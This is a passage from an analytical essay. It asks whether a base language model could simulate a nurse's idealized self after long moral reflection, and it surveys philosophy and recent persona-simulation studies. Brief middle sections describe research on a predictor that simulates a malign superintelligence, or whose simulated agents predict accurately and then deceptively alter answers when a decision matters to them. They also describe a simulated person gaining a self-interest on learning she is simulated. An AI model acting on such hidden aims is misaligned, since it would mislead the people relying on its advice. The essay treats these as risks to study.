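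On digital minds the imbalance is likely to be worse. Philosophers, programmers and novelists have written a good deal about whether software could deserve rights, while ward nurses have written very little. A model writing as a nurse on this subject has to combine what it has learned about nurses with opinions that came mostly from other people. The base models in the survey study also shrank the differences between groups, and the same effect here would move the simulated nurse's opinions further towards the average writer's.

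The prior includes moral opinions too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) looked for them in four openly available base models without giving the models any human moral judgements. Their method searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. Measured against people's judgements of everyday cases, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for a 7B Mistral model. It helped much less when the model had to say which of two outcomes was more pleasant, raising Llama's accuracy from 52% to 60%.

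So a base model already has something like a moral outlook, and on everyday matters it is fairly conventional. The everyday cases came from a benchmark that excluded ambiguous items, so the results show little about questions that divide people. The same study tested whether models affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 groups of people. The base models made errors in 11.97% of cases and their chat versions in 9.85%, which suggests that later training changed this part of the outlook only slightly.

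### How people write about changing their minds

The model also has to learn from its training text what long reflection does to a person, and published accounts are a poor sample. People tend to write about large changes in their outlook. Someone who reconsidered her duties for ten years and kept her original view has little to publish. A model that learned from such accounts would probably overestimate how much reflection changes people's views.

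The genre a text resembles also affects what the simulator supplies. The narrator of a conversion story was wrong, went through a crisis and now sees the truth. If Ana's reflection starts to resemble a conversion story, she may end up certain of something she used to reject. Manifestos usually derive everything from one principle, which would suit her badly because her letter about the loan and her account of the ward rest on different principles. Science fiction contains many of the longest treatments of digital minds, and it tends to portray them as oppressed or dangerous because stories about contented ones would be dull.

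These are guesses, worth testing, about how a model would continue a long reflection. If they are right, two runs with the same letters could reach opposite verdicts because one came to resemble a memoir and the other a thriller. This could happen even if Ana didn't become a harmful character in either run.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in getting a model to predict real research rather than a parody. A post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. They suggest giving the model more evidence that the document is real, such as reviews from other sources, and training it on text that includes dates and web addresses. Ana's family could likewise add her brother's replies and date every entry.

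That would help with a reflection of a few months, but a real document can't contain a century of one nurse's thought. Hubinger and colleagues also found that an older model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, often labeled newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when it was dated 2100. They drew only the weak conclusion that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If newer models do the same, a heading that dates Ana's conclusions to 2126 could by itself lead the model to write them as science fiction.

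A simulated person might also realize that she is a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that asks a simulated Bill Gates for advice so often that he realizes his answers are running the business. A simulated Ana who had been thinking for a hundred years would have even more reason to suspect that she was simulated. If she realized it, she would have a personal interest in votes for digital minds that the real Ana doesn't share.

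### Text too wise for a human author

The adviser is supposed to be wiser than the person, which Hubinger and colleagues argue is itself a problem. A predictor infers who wrote a text partly from how good it is. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. If AI systems come to write better moral philosophy than people do, a predictor will also attribute the best moral philosophy to an AI system.

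Suppose the model's initial odds that an AI system wrote a document like Ana's reflection are 1 to 20. If text of this quality is 100 times more likely to come from an AI system than from a human, the odds are multiplied by 100 to become 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Most of what follows will then be the model's prediction of what an AI system would write. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the text were only ten times more likely to come from an AI system, the probability would be about 33%. Hubinger and colleagues expect the initial odds to rise as AI systems publish more, and the multiplier to rise as those systems improve.

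Hubinger and colleagues' evidence is a single example. They had text-davinci-002 write a short article about the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they asked about the author at the top of the page instead, it named a "Sophia". The model may have changed its guess after seeing its own text, but a line about authorship at the end of an article may also be more common when the author is an AI system. The model had also had some training after pretraining, which they say might have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

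They most fear a model that predicts a malign superintelligence. For Ana, a more ordinary problem seems more likely. Most AI writing on the web comes from commercial assistants, so a base model that infers an AI author will probably predict something like an assistant. Her family would have chosen a base model to avoid the Assistant, but would get it anyway once the reflection became good enough for the model to infer an AI author.

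The letters give less protection than one might expect. They are strong evidence that a human wrote them, but much weaker evidence of who wrote the reflection after them, because documents in which a chatbot's commentary follows a person's own papers are no longer unusual.

The people running the scheme would themselves supply much of the evidence that an AI is the author. If the model is calibrated, its own sentences shouldn't change its odds of an AI author on average, for the reason that applied to the deceiver. But a heading that promises extraordinary wisdom does raise those odds, and so does keeping the wisest of twenty drafts. Hubinger and colleagues say the problem arises when someone asks for more than humans would be likely to produce, so the family could ask only for what a thoughtful nurse might write after a year's reading. That would keep the advice within the short distance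 that Yudkowsky thought suitable for one person helping another, but it would give up most of the idealization.

As another remedy, Hubinger and colleagues consider training a model only on older text. A base model whose training text ended before chatbots were common would be unlikely to attribute a text to one, but it would also have less knowledge and probably reason less well. Giving a newer model a reflection with an old date is riskier, because the model may detect that the date conflicts with its training data and treat the reflection as fiction or as an attempt to deceive it.

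### The simplest process that fits the letters

Christiano (2011) raised a more basic problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*, a few months before he published his own proposal. Some formal schemes identify a person with the shortest computer program that reproduces her recorded behaviour, but Christiano warned that this program might not describe her. If the universe follows simple laws, the program may describe the whole universe, and nobody would learn anything about her in particular. It may also describe a more powerful agent that is simulating her and can alter her answers for its own purposes.

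Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this argument. The Solomonoff prior is an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives each a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, but running time costs nothing. Xu lists four programs that all predict what a person will type next:

- one simulates her and her surroundings;
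- one simulates the whole Earth and reads off her typing;
- one simulates the universe from its beginning and does the same;
- one simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

Describing the beginning of the universe may take fewer bits than describing the Earth today, so the program that runs longest could also be the shortest. If the fourth program is the shortest, its inhabitants could predict her accurately until a decision mattered to them and then change the answer.

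Xu discusses several objections, including that simulating other universes might take more of those inhabitants' resources than the influence is worth, and that groups with different aims might cancel out one another's influence. He replies to the second that one simple universe could have most of the influence over a given decision. A more direct objection for language models is that training doesn't search through all programs. It adjusts a network that does far too little computation per token to simulate a universe, so this risk to Ana is small.

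The more ordinary part of Christiano's warning still applies to Ana. Suppose two descriptions fit her letters equally well. One describes Ana herself. The other matches Ana on everything the letters mention and a kind-hearted nurse from popular fiction on everything else. The second is shorter because it needs no further details about Ana. If it is twenty bits shorter, a prior that favours simplicity makes it about a million times more likely, and the letters can't reduce that lead. Language models don't measure simplicity in exactly this way, but the same choice arises whenever a question goes beyond the letters.

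### Judging what is good for someone in the long run

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) tests what happens when a model judges what would be good for a person instead of predicting what she wants. In political theory, a delegate is a representative who votes as the voters would, and a trustee is one who uses independent judgement on their behalf. The paper compares the trustee's role with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

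The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 Americans with detailed biographies. Four assistants, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then voted for each of them on a series of policies. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for that person, in one version by giving scores from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores as

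U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δ⁵u₅,

where δ sets how much the future counts, and took the vote with the higher total. In another version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score. The researchers also asked each model for its own position with no biography, which they called its default.

On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default. These votes agreed with the default more often than the delegate's votes did, by 20 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15 for Claude Sonnet, 13 for Claude Haiku and 10 for GPT-4o-mini. For example, average support across the four models for more immigration into the United States rose from about 59% to 92%. The defaults on contested issues tended to be liberal, and the votes of Republicans and people on low incomes moved most. Democrats' agreement with the default fell slightly.

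On questions where experts largely agree, such as the need to cut carbon emissions, the trustee's votes generally moved towards the experts, as a better-informed person's votes should. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all these questions, so the same pull towards the default could explain this result too. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs depended on the wording, and its votes moved slightly away from the experts on average.

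Some of the movement on contested issues may also be a fair estimate of people's interests. A low-income voter might gain from universal healthcare, whatever her party. This doesn't help much with Ana's questions, because she wants to know what she would value, not which policy would make her better off.

Fulay and colleagues' results show that a detailed biography isn't enough to keep a model's opinions out of its answers when the task changes from prediction to judgement. The effect was larger in the larger model from each company, so a more capable model may not solve the problem. However, the study tested assistants rather than base models, and nobody can check the votes of invented people, so the results don't show that a base model would behave the same way with a default of its own.

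In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average. A model then predicted how each would answer a standard questionnaire that measures 19 values with three questions apiece. Its predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they cared about self-direction, meaning independent thought and choice, and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. The same error could distort Ana's answer on kin if part of her sense of duty is loyalty to the way her family has always done things.

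In interviews, some participants complained that the model had read too much into particular remarks, and others that it had defaulted to archetypes. It sometimes gave the record too much weight and sometimes too little, so replacing the ten in the weighting rule with any other single value would not describe its behavior. Even so, 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A portrait that made Ana a little too independent might convince her just as easily.

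### Choices that change the chooser

For some questions, there is no relevant record to collect. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if it leads to an experience whose value a person can't know beforehand and which may also change what she values. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks whether AI could help with such choices, assuming for the sake of argument that it draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. He concludes that AI still couldn't make the choice rational, because the necessary data don't exist.

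He considers a proposed system that would predict a patient's wishes from emails, blog posts and similar material. Suppose a woman used it to decide whether to have children, and it knew how often she watched videos of babies. To predict anything from that fact, the system needs a generalization, such as that people who watch more of these videos get more out of parenthood. That generalization comes from other people. The system could instead use one drawn only from her own past, perhaps that she tends to enjoy whatever she has written about warmly, but she has never been a parent. So the prediction reflects either other people's values about parenthood or her own values about something else.

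The same dilemma applies to predicting Ana's views on digital minds. If the model reasons that people who treat all patients alike usually favour votes for digital minds, it is using her interview, but the generalization comes from its prior. The prior includes assumptions about which opinions go together as well as average opinions, so it can still have a great deal of influence even when the record is long.

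One could object that Villiger asks too much, because Ana's brother also relies on generalizations when he guesses what she would think. If his guesses are good, she may not care where they came from. Villiger replies that even accurate predictions would leave a question of value open. If parenthood will change what a person wants, someone still has to decide how much her present and future wishes should count.

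A century of reflection would probably be a transformative experience too, and it is a harder case than parenthood. Someone considering having a child can talk to parents, but nobody has reflected for a century, so the model has no similar people to generalize from. Villiger also considers a "digital twin" that a model has put through simulated parenthood. He notes that the twin only imitates a changed person, and he sees no reason to prefer talking to it over talking to a real parent who used to be much like oneself. By the same argument, Ana might learn more from a retired nurse who had spent ten years reading philosophy.

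### One prior for another

Leaving out safety training replaces one prior with another. A base model hasn't been trained to speak as the Assistant, but where the person's letters end, it still has to draw on the people and genres in its training text. The two priors are also related. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* describes a hypothesis that developers form an assistant's character from fragments of many people in the pre-training text, and that the assistant inherits its values from those fragments. If this is right, later training selects and narrows what was already in the base model rather than adding bias to a neutral one.

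The exchange may still be worthwhile. A base model's prior is broader, so its simulated Anas should disagree with each other more often about digital minds, which would show the family that the letters don't settle the question. An aligned model is more likely to give the same answer every time, and the family could mistake that consistency for knowledge. The family only benefits from the broader prior if they run the simulation many times. A single reflection from a base model is one draw from a wide range of opinions, and it could be further from Ana's real view than the Assistant's would have been.

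A richer record would fill the gaps that exist by accident. If the interviewer had asked Ana about minds and machines and got twenty relevant statements, the answer in the weighting example would rise from 30% to 63%. *Is He Extroverted? (2026)* introduces a test of whether models can identify which missing facts about a person would affect her choice in a given situation. The family could use a model this way to help choose questions while Ana was still alive to answer them, though the model might overlook facts that matter to her but to few other people.

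The kind of material matters as much as the amount. *PersonaForge (2026)*, a paper on simulated users, cites earlier findings that descriptions of people's traits and backgrounds explain less than 10% of the variation in how they label text. In its own experiments, removing a simulated user's connected memories changed its behaviour more than removing any other single component. Removing personality, flaws or habits individually made little difference, but removing all three did. These results favour giving the simulator accounts of what Ana did and why over a list of her virtues. Kang and colleagues report that short samples of a person's own dialogue can tie a base model to that person, so recorded conversations would be worth including.

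Letters that show Ana changing her mind would be especially useful. If she gave up a belief about her brother after hearing his side, the model would have some evidence of how she responds to an argument, not just of what she believed at the time. Using that evidence to simulate her response to an argument about digital minds would still require assuming that she would treat it the same way.

More material of this kind wouldn't show what Ana would think after a reflection she never carried out, or separate her values from her mistakes. The loan might show that she puts family first, or that she gave in to pressure and regretted it. An idealized adviser should keep the value but correct the mistake. A letter explaining her reasons helps, as long as she understood them herself. On subjects she had never considered, even a long interview would partly record opinions she formed while answering.

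## Whether a changed mind can be told from a failed simulation

Ana's family can use letters held back from the model to test how well it portrays the opinions she already had. They have no such letters for the opinions she would reach after a century of reflection, because she never reached them. The family want those later opinions because they may differ from her actual ones.

This makes a surprising conclusion ambiguous. Suppose the simulated Ana reflects for three thousand pages and decides that she owes her brother no more than she owes a stranger. She may have noticed something the real Ana missed, or the model may have drifted away from simulating her. In a survey simulation, an answer that differs from the person's own is an error, but here it could be the simulation's most useful result.

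Suppose the family thinks there is an 80% chance that the simulation is still sound. Suppose also that sound reflection would overturn a view like this one 30% of the time, and that a drifted simulation would overturn it 60% of the time. The probability that the surprising verdict came from a sound simulation is then

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67.

If sound reflection overturned such views only 10% of the time, the probability that the simulation had worked would be 40%. The family's confidence therefore depends on how often long reflection changes people's minds, and nobody can measure that without people who have reflected for a century. A verdict that Ana already agreed with would raise the probability only from 80% to about 88% or 90%.

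Parts of the reflection can still be checked. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim for, points out that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes people who know more and think better. Knowledge and competence can be tested against the world today, it notes, but what such people would want can't be. The family could check whether the simulated Ana has her facts right about the hospital appeal, but not whether she weighs them as an idealized Ana would.

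### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once favoured the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why he came to doubt that this view can supply a single authoritative standard. Much of the trouble comes from the word "because", which implies that the idealized self's attitudes make the thing valuable for the person, rather than detect a value that was already there.

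He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot built to maximize paperclips. Engineers could read Clippy's goal in its code, then make the robot smarter while checking that the goal stayed the same. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions rather than a written goal, and idealization is supposed to turn that tangle into coherent values. Nobody can check idealization by asking whether it preserved the person's values, because idealization determines what those values are.

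Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines and computes something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a dreadful mistake. Joe knows he would agree if he went through the same process, but he still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has turned into an alien descended from him.

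The same doubt arises in much smaller cases. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to him too. His idealized self will regard the book as a revelation if it has read it, and as brainwashing if it hasn't. Carlsmith considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message was. Someone who can be talked into anything by a fiery speaker isn't gaining insight. But people also become attached to whichever town and family they happen to grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. And some dangerous ideas may take hold precisely because of their content.

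The test is still worth running on a simulated Ana. In a fresh run, the family could have someone argue just as skilfully for the opposite conclusion and see whether she accepts that too. If she does, her agreement in the first run means very little.

Loeb (1995) had made a related complaint about theories that define a person's good as what information would cause her to want. A blow to the head could also cause new desires, and these theories leave out the sense in which the desires caused by information are supposed to be an improvement.

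Specifying that a person has full information also doesn't specify the order in which they learn it. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics and starts spending time with libertarians. If that person had met someone else, they might have developed a different outlook. Similarly, Ana might settle on different principles if she read about abandoned patients before duties to family than if she read the same books in the opposite order.

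Carlsmith thinks almost any process would pass if the test were whether the finished self approves of how it came about. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing, since it got them to pursue paperclips. Asking the present Ana to choose the process avoids this circularity, but she may be torn about how to reflect, and her opinions about method would not be scrutinized as all her other opinions are. Adding more supervision doesn't settle the matter either, because if ten copies of Ana should spend a thousand years checking each step, it's hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't spend a million.

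### Whether a fully informed Ana could speak for her

Older objections question whether the idealized person is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. Besides raising worries about changing outlooks and contemptuous advisers, he asked how an adviser could learn what different lives are like. crazy88 and the co-author explain that this argument assumes that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, if a version of Ana had spent forty years as a hermit, those years would affect how she experienced a hospital ward.

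Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible way round this. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The procedure might also drive her mad. Requiring that she stay sane may not help, because perhaps nobody enough like Ana to speak for her could go through it and stay sane.

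Sobel also doubted that an adviser without human limits would value things as people do. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he says these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana, for instance, may be loyal to her brother partly because she has one life and can look after only a few people in it.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the common idea that someone could view all her possible lives from above and compare them. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, sets out two arguments, one of which is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults and lack the empathy to see that this hurts them. Her fully informed self would need that empathy to understand the situation, but the woman may be no more moved by that self's advice than someone who hates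 chocolate would be by an imaginary self who adores it.

Rosati also argues that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity changes the person, and appreciating either life takes a certain kind of person. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to change so much between them that she would have no stable personality from which to prefer one.

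Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Whether ordinary people would care about its advice is, he says, an empirical question. He also thinks her arguments might not apply to an adviser who knew everything the person was capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. The writer gwern goes further in *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's paper, arguing that Sobel assumes the adviser must never be wrong and that nearly all of his argument fails without that assumption.

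This is a strong reply on behalf of a simulated Ana, whose advice is only meant to be evidence. But one part of Sobel's case applies more strongly to a language model than to his imaginary adviser, because the model cannot live another life and knows other lives only from text. gwern mentions Anton Tupa's reply that someone can judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it, and the scheme needs something like that to be true.

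Rosati also worried that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu tries to answer this by treating people's ideals as part of their motives. If Ana once said she hoped to treat strangers as family, the simulated Ana should start from that hope as well as from what she usually did.

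### Choosing an idealization and carrying it out

All these difficulties would remain even if the simulator were perfect. An exact copy of Ana's mind would still need someone to decide what it read, in what order and for how long. A language model might also drift while carrying out those instructions.

A 2005 argument by David Enoch, which gwern quotes, helps to separate the two problems. People have a reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch uses this comparison against the kind of theory Carlsmith discusses. If the idealized self's attitudes create value, they have no independent truth to track, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer them to the person's present attitudes.

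Once the family has fixed what Ana reads, in what order and for how long, there is at least a rough fact about what she would conclude, and the language model can get it wrong. But the family has nothing else to check the model's answer against.

Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in a comment on crazy88 and the co-author's essay. An accurate model of the woman with the glass of bleach will predict that she drinks it. To advise her, the machine must replace her belief that it is water with its own knowledge, then run her decision again. Watching her can test the prediction but not the altered decision. Yudkowsky also compares the task to chess, where programmers could begin to approximate good moves, without being able to compute perfect ones, because they could say exactly what counts as winning. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good reflection for Ana.

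Two simulated Anas might disagree because they read the same books in a different order, or because the model stopped simulating Ana accurately. The transcripts could look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the family has to decide which order it trusts, or accept that Ana's values don't settle the question. In the second, the family needs a better model.

Some evidence suggests that models don't carry out even a simple instruction to be more or less reflective. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), simulated people were supposed to differ in how much they reflect, but in four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them answered every question on one test correctly. On scenarios closer to everyday reasoning, the researchers couldn't tell whether the responses reflected a stereotype of a reflective person or an assistant's habit of recommending authoritative sources.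 A simulated Ana might likewise sound thoughtful from the first page because the model always sounds thoughtful, in which case her thoughtfulness would not be evidence of what reflection does to her.

Letting the model think for longer may not help. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the Pew Research Center found, much as Hu and colleagues had, that models matched real respondents about equally well on low, medium and high reasoning settings. This is weak evidence that the extra reasoning mostly did not change the simulated people's opinions.

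### Comparing many runs

The most obvious check is to run the simulation many times from the same letters and see whether the verdicts agree. If Ana ends up despising her brother in only one run out of fifty, the family can attribute that to chance.

It can't catch an error that all the runs share. Suppose the verdict is a level of support for votes for digital minds, from 0 to 100. Let b be the distance between the average run and the idealized Ana's real verdict, and let σ be the spread of the runs around their own average. The typical error after averaging n independent runs is

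√(b² + σ²/n).

If b is 25 and σ is 20, a single run is typically off by 32 points and the average of a hundred runs by 25. Yet that average would look precise, because it would vary by only about 2 points if the family repeated the whole exercise. Part of b comes from the model's prior, which every run shares. Using several models would help only to the extent that their training texts differ.

Simulated people also tend to agree more once they interact, which is a problem for a parliament of Anas. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions moved towards neutral over time on every topic, with every model, network and recommendation system tested. Agreement after a debate may therefore come from the simulator rather than from a change of mind. The family would do better to collect each Ana's verdict before the debate.

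Consistency within one simulated person doesn't show that she is accurate either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated Americans with real ones who had answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. The real people moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With a Qwen model and the usual ways of making personas more varied, the simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Adjusting these personas' answers to be as consistent as real people's made the simulated members of each party converge on one typical set of opinions. With a Gemma model, nearly every kind of persona switched sides less often than real people did.

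So a simulated Ana might change her mind too easily or too rarely, depending on the model. Bang and colleagues' method gives each simulated person lasting differences from her party on particular issues, which reduced switching to 7.4% with Qwen. They invented those differences at random because they wanted a realistic public rather than a match for any individual. For Ana, the real differences would have to come from her letters.

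Disagreement between runs is informative too, if the family varies one thing at a time. They could repeat the same reading in the same order to see how much the verdict varies by chance, then shuffle the order and see whether it varies more. If it does, either Ana would be sensitive to the order, as Carlsmith fears, or the model is more sensitive than she would be. The comparison can't show which, but research on real and simulated people gives some idea. Bang and colleagues found that reading a news-style frame moved real people's opinions on the framed topic by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, while simulated people defined by a demographic profile moved by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. If the wording of an argument sways the simulated Ana, the cause is therefore probably the model's weakness rather than her own.

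Carlsmith thinks that partial agreement among idealized selves could still rule out some options. His own may want incompatible worlds, but he doubts that any plausible one would devote itself to eating bricks. Similarly, running the simulation many times seems most useful for rejecting verdicts that hardly any simulated Ana reaches, and the family shouldn't treat the most common verdict as hers.

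### Small steps, each approved by the stage before

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, apparently Christiano, proposes another safeguard. (Carlsmith's reply mentions the commenter's detailed proposal of 2012.) The commenter concedes that almost any idealization may approve of itself afterwards, and suggests taking "little baby steps", in which each version of the person accepts the next as an improvement. Ana might first approve a version of herself who has slept well and isn't short of money. That Ana could then approve a version who has also read some philosophy, and so on.

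Approval is harder to get before a change than after it. The altruist who has not yet read the egoist novel can refuse to read it, even though he knows he would later be glad he had. Requiring approval beforehand should catch any large, sudden change that the earlier Ana finds repellent, including becoming an open manipulator.

This check is much weaker against gradual change. Suppose each stage accepts any successor whose support for putting family first is within 5 points of its own, and each step lowers that support by 2 points. After forty steps, support could fall from 90 to 10 without any stage refusing its successor. Asking the original Ana to judge every tenth stage would reveal the total change, but she might refuse an Ana who had learned something as readily as one who had drifted.

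A language model would also generate the Ana who approves each step. An Ana who has already drifted would then check the next step, and a model that tends to agree with whatever it has just written might approve nearly anything. The family could have the real Ana approve the early steps, or ask a simulated Ana freshly started from the letters. A fresh Ana wouldn't share the accumulated drift, but she would still have the model's prior.

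Christiano accepts that even the simplest improvement can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, much as the first steps of reforming a group can change who holds power in it. A rested Ana may feel more generous to strangers, but the tired Ana wasn't obviously mistaken about her brother. Christiano also expects the method to lose its usefulness quickly once it has fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, because the remaining choices between idealizations are themselves hard questions of value. Simulating a century of reflection would go well past that point.

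No published study seems to have tested whether step-by-step approval keeps a simulated person faithful to a real one. In a fairly easy first experiment, researchers could secretly push the simulated person towards a different character at various speeds and record how soon an earlier stage refused to go on.

### Predicting changes of mind that really happened

Some people leave a record of changing their minds. A model could read everything such a person wrote up to a certain date, learn what arguments and events she encountered afterwards, and predict what she came to think. This is the only one of the checks that compares a simulated change of mind with a real one.

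Ana's letters cover about thirty years, so the family could give the model the letters from the first twenty years and see whether it predicts her opinions in the last ten. A model that turned every reflection into a conversion story would do badly, as would a model that kept her opinions as they were in the twentieth year, if they did later change.

If only 10% of people change their view on a question over ten years, a model that always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time. A test of the simulation should therefore measure how well the model identifies the people who changed and the direction of the change. Using published diaries carries another risk, because the model may have been trained on the later entries. Private letters mostly avoid this, although a recent model's training data would still reflect how public opinion moved in the meantime.

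*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published test, and its results are discouraging. It used records of 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen what others in their network thought, and could then revise their ratings. The researchers gave 12 models each person's demographic details and personality scores, then showed them exactly what that person had seen. The models' changes correlated only weakly with the people's changes and were larger on average.

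Proma and colleagues also measured how closely each change tracked the gap between a person's first rating and the average rating they were shown. The correlation was about 0.32 for real people and averaged 0.47 for the six models that don't reason before answering. It was higher than in people for 11 of the 12 models. Reading what others think might therefore pull a simulated Ana towards their views more strongly than it would pull the real one.

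The test was hard, and the models had little information about each person. Even their first ratings correlated with people's own at no more than 0.31, so they represented each person poorly before anything changed. The changes also happened within one short session and in response to other people's ratings, which is very different from thinking about arguments for years. A model given thirty years of a person's letters could do much better.

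Researchers have studied longer periods less. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) includes a forecasting task based on a survey of the same Americans, conducted six times between 1986 and 2019, and calls this kind of simulation unsolved. The survey covers the course of people's lives more than their moral reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a test on letters or diaries that record a moral change of mind.

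Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can simulate an idealized self, because people also change their minds for reasons other than reflection. Ana may have grown less generous in her fifties because she was exhausted or her new colleagues were cynical. A good predictor has to reproduce that change, even though an idealized adviser should leave it out. Researchers could partly address this by choosing people whose circumstances were closer to ideal for reflection, such as students who kept diaries during a long ethics course. The test would then show whether the model can predict how a person's views change over a few years of honest thinking, but the family would still have to trust it for the remaining decades.

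### Letting Ana read the reasoning

If Ana is alive, she can read and judge the reasoning that led her simulated self to its verdict. She is well placed to spot a false memory of the loan, a motive she never had or an argument that doesn't follow. This also partly answers Loeb's complaint, because she learns the reasons for a new desire and not just that a process produced it.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that on Railton's theory a person's informed self can't want her to want something that would be irrational for her, so there has to be some rational way for her to acquire the desire. What the informed self can reasonably recommend is therefore limited by what it can reliably convey to her. By that standard, galaxy Joe shouldn't expect Joe to want the mirrored machines, however good they are. A simulated Ana would have to give only verdicts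 that the real Ana could come to understand.

The drawback is that Ana would reject some real insights because she couldn't follow them. She might also accept errors, since a text in her own voice could persuade her with bad reasons. Professional auditors of simulated people face the same difficulty. Under the audit rules in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, a reasoned change of mind doesn't by itself contradict the assigned persona. That is sensible, but the auditor must still decide which changes are reasoned.

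The written reasons may also have had little to do with the verdict. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) separates two questions about a simulated agent: whether its conclusion follows from its reasoning, and whether its action matches its conclusion. The paper suggests that a character could describe its persona faithfully while a cautious prior shared by all the characters steered its actions. Checking only outcomes and stated conclusions would miss this. The paper doesn't test the idea in richer social simulations, but it gives Ana a reason to examine the steps as well as the verdict.

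If the simulated Ana says that one argument about equal need changed her mind, the family can remove that argument and run the reflection again several times. If she usually reaches the same verdict without it, the argument probably wasn't what changed her mind. This test can identify reasons that don't affect the model's verdict, but it can't show that the reasons that do affect it would have mattered to the real Ana.

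If Ana has died, her family must judge in her place. They may remember the loan well enough to catch a false account of it, but they can only guess whether she would have found an argument convincing.

### How much authority an idealized self has

Carlsmith thinks a person must partly create her values by choosing, and can't forever defer to what some other version of her would choose. He doesn't conclude that one of these checks will eventually identify the true idealized self. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every method of idealization led to it. What someone would become under certain conditions is one more fact, and she still has to decide how to respond to it. *On the limits of idealized values* ends by treating hypothetical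 selves as "candidate advisors", who have only the authority the living person gives them.

He still listens to one of them. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to obey. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary, and his trust fades as he imagines it becoming stranger.

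In a comment, Christiano defends deference on practical grounds. People often have to decide while they are busy or frightened, and they can often describe a calmer version of themselves whom they would trust more, including about how to reflect further. Carlsmith agrees that deferring to a self reached by small steps seems reasonable. On this argument, an adviser only has to do better than Ana would on her own.

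The argument assumes, however, that the adviser really is a calmer Ana. Ana could follow the advice about kin and strangers for a month and see whether she still agreed with it, but she couldn't try out a verdict on votes for digital minds that way.

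## Whether an aligned model can check the output without imposing its values

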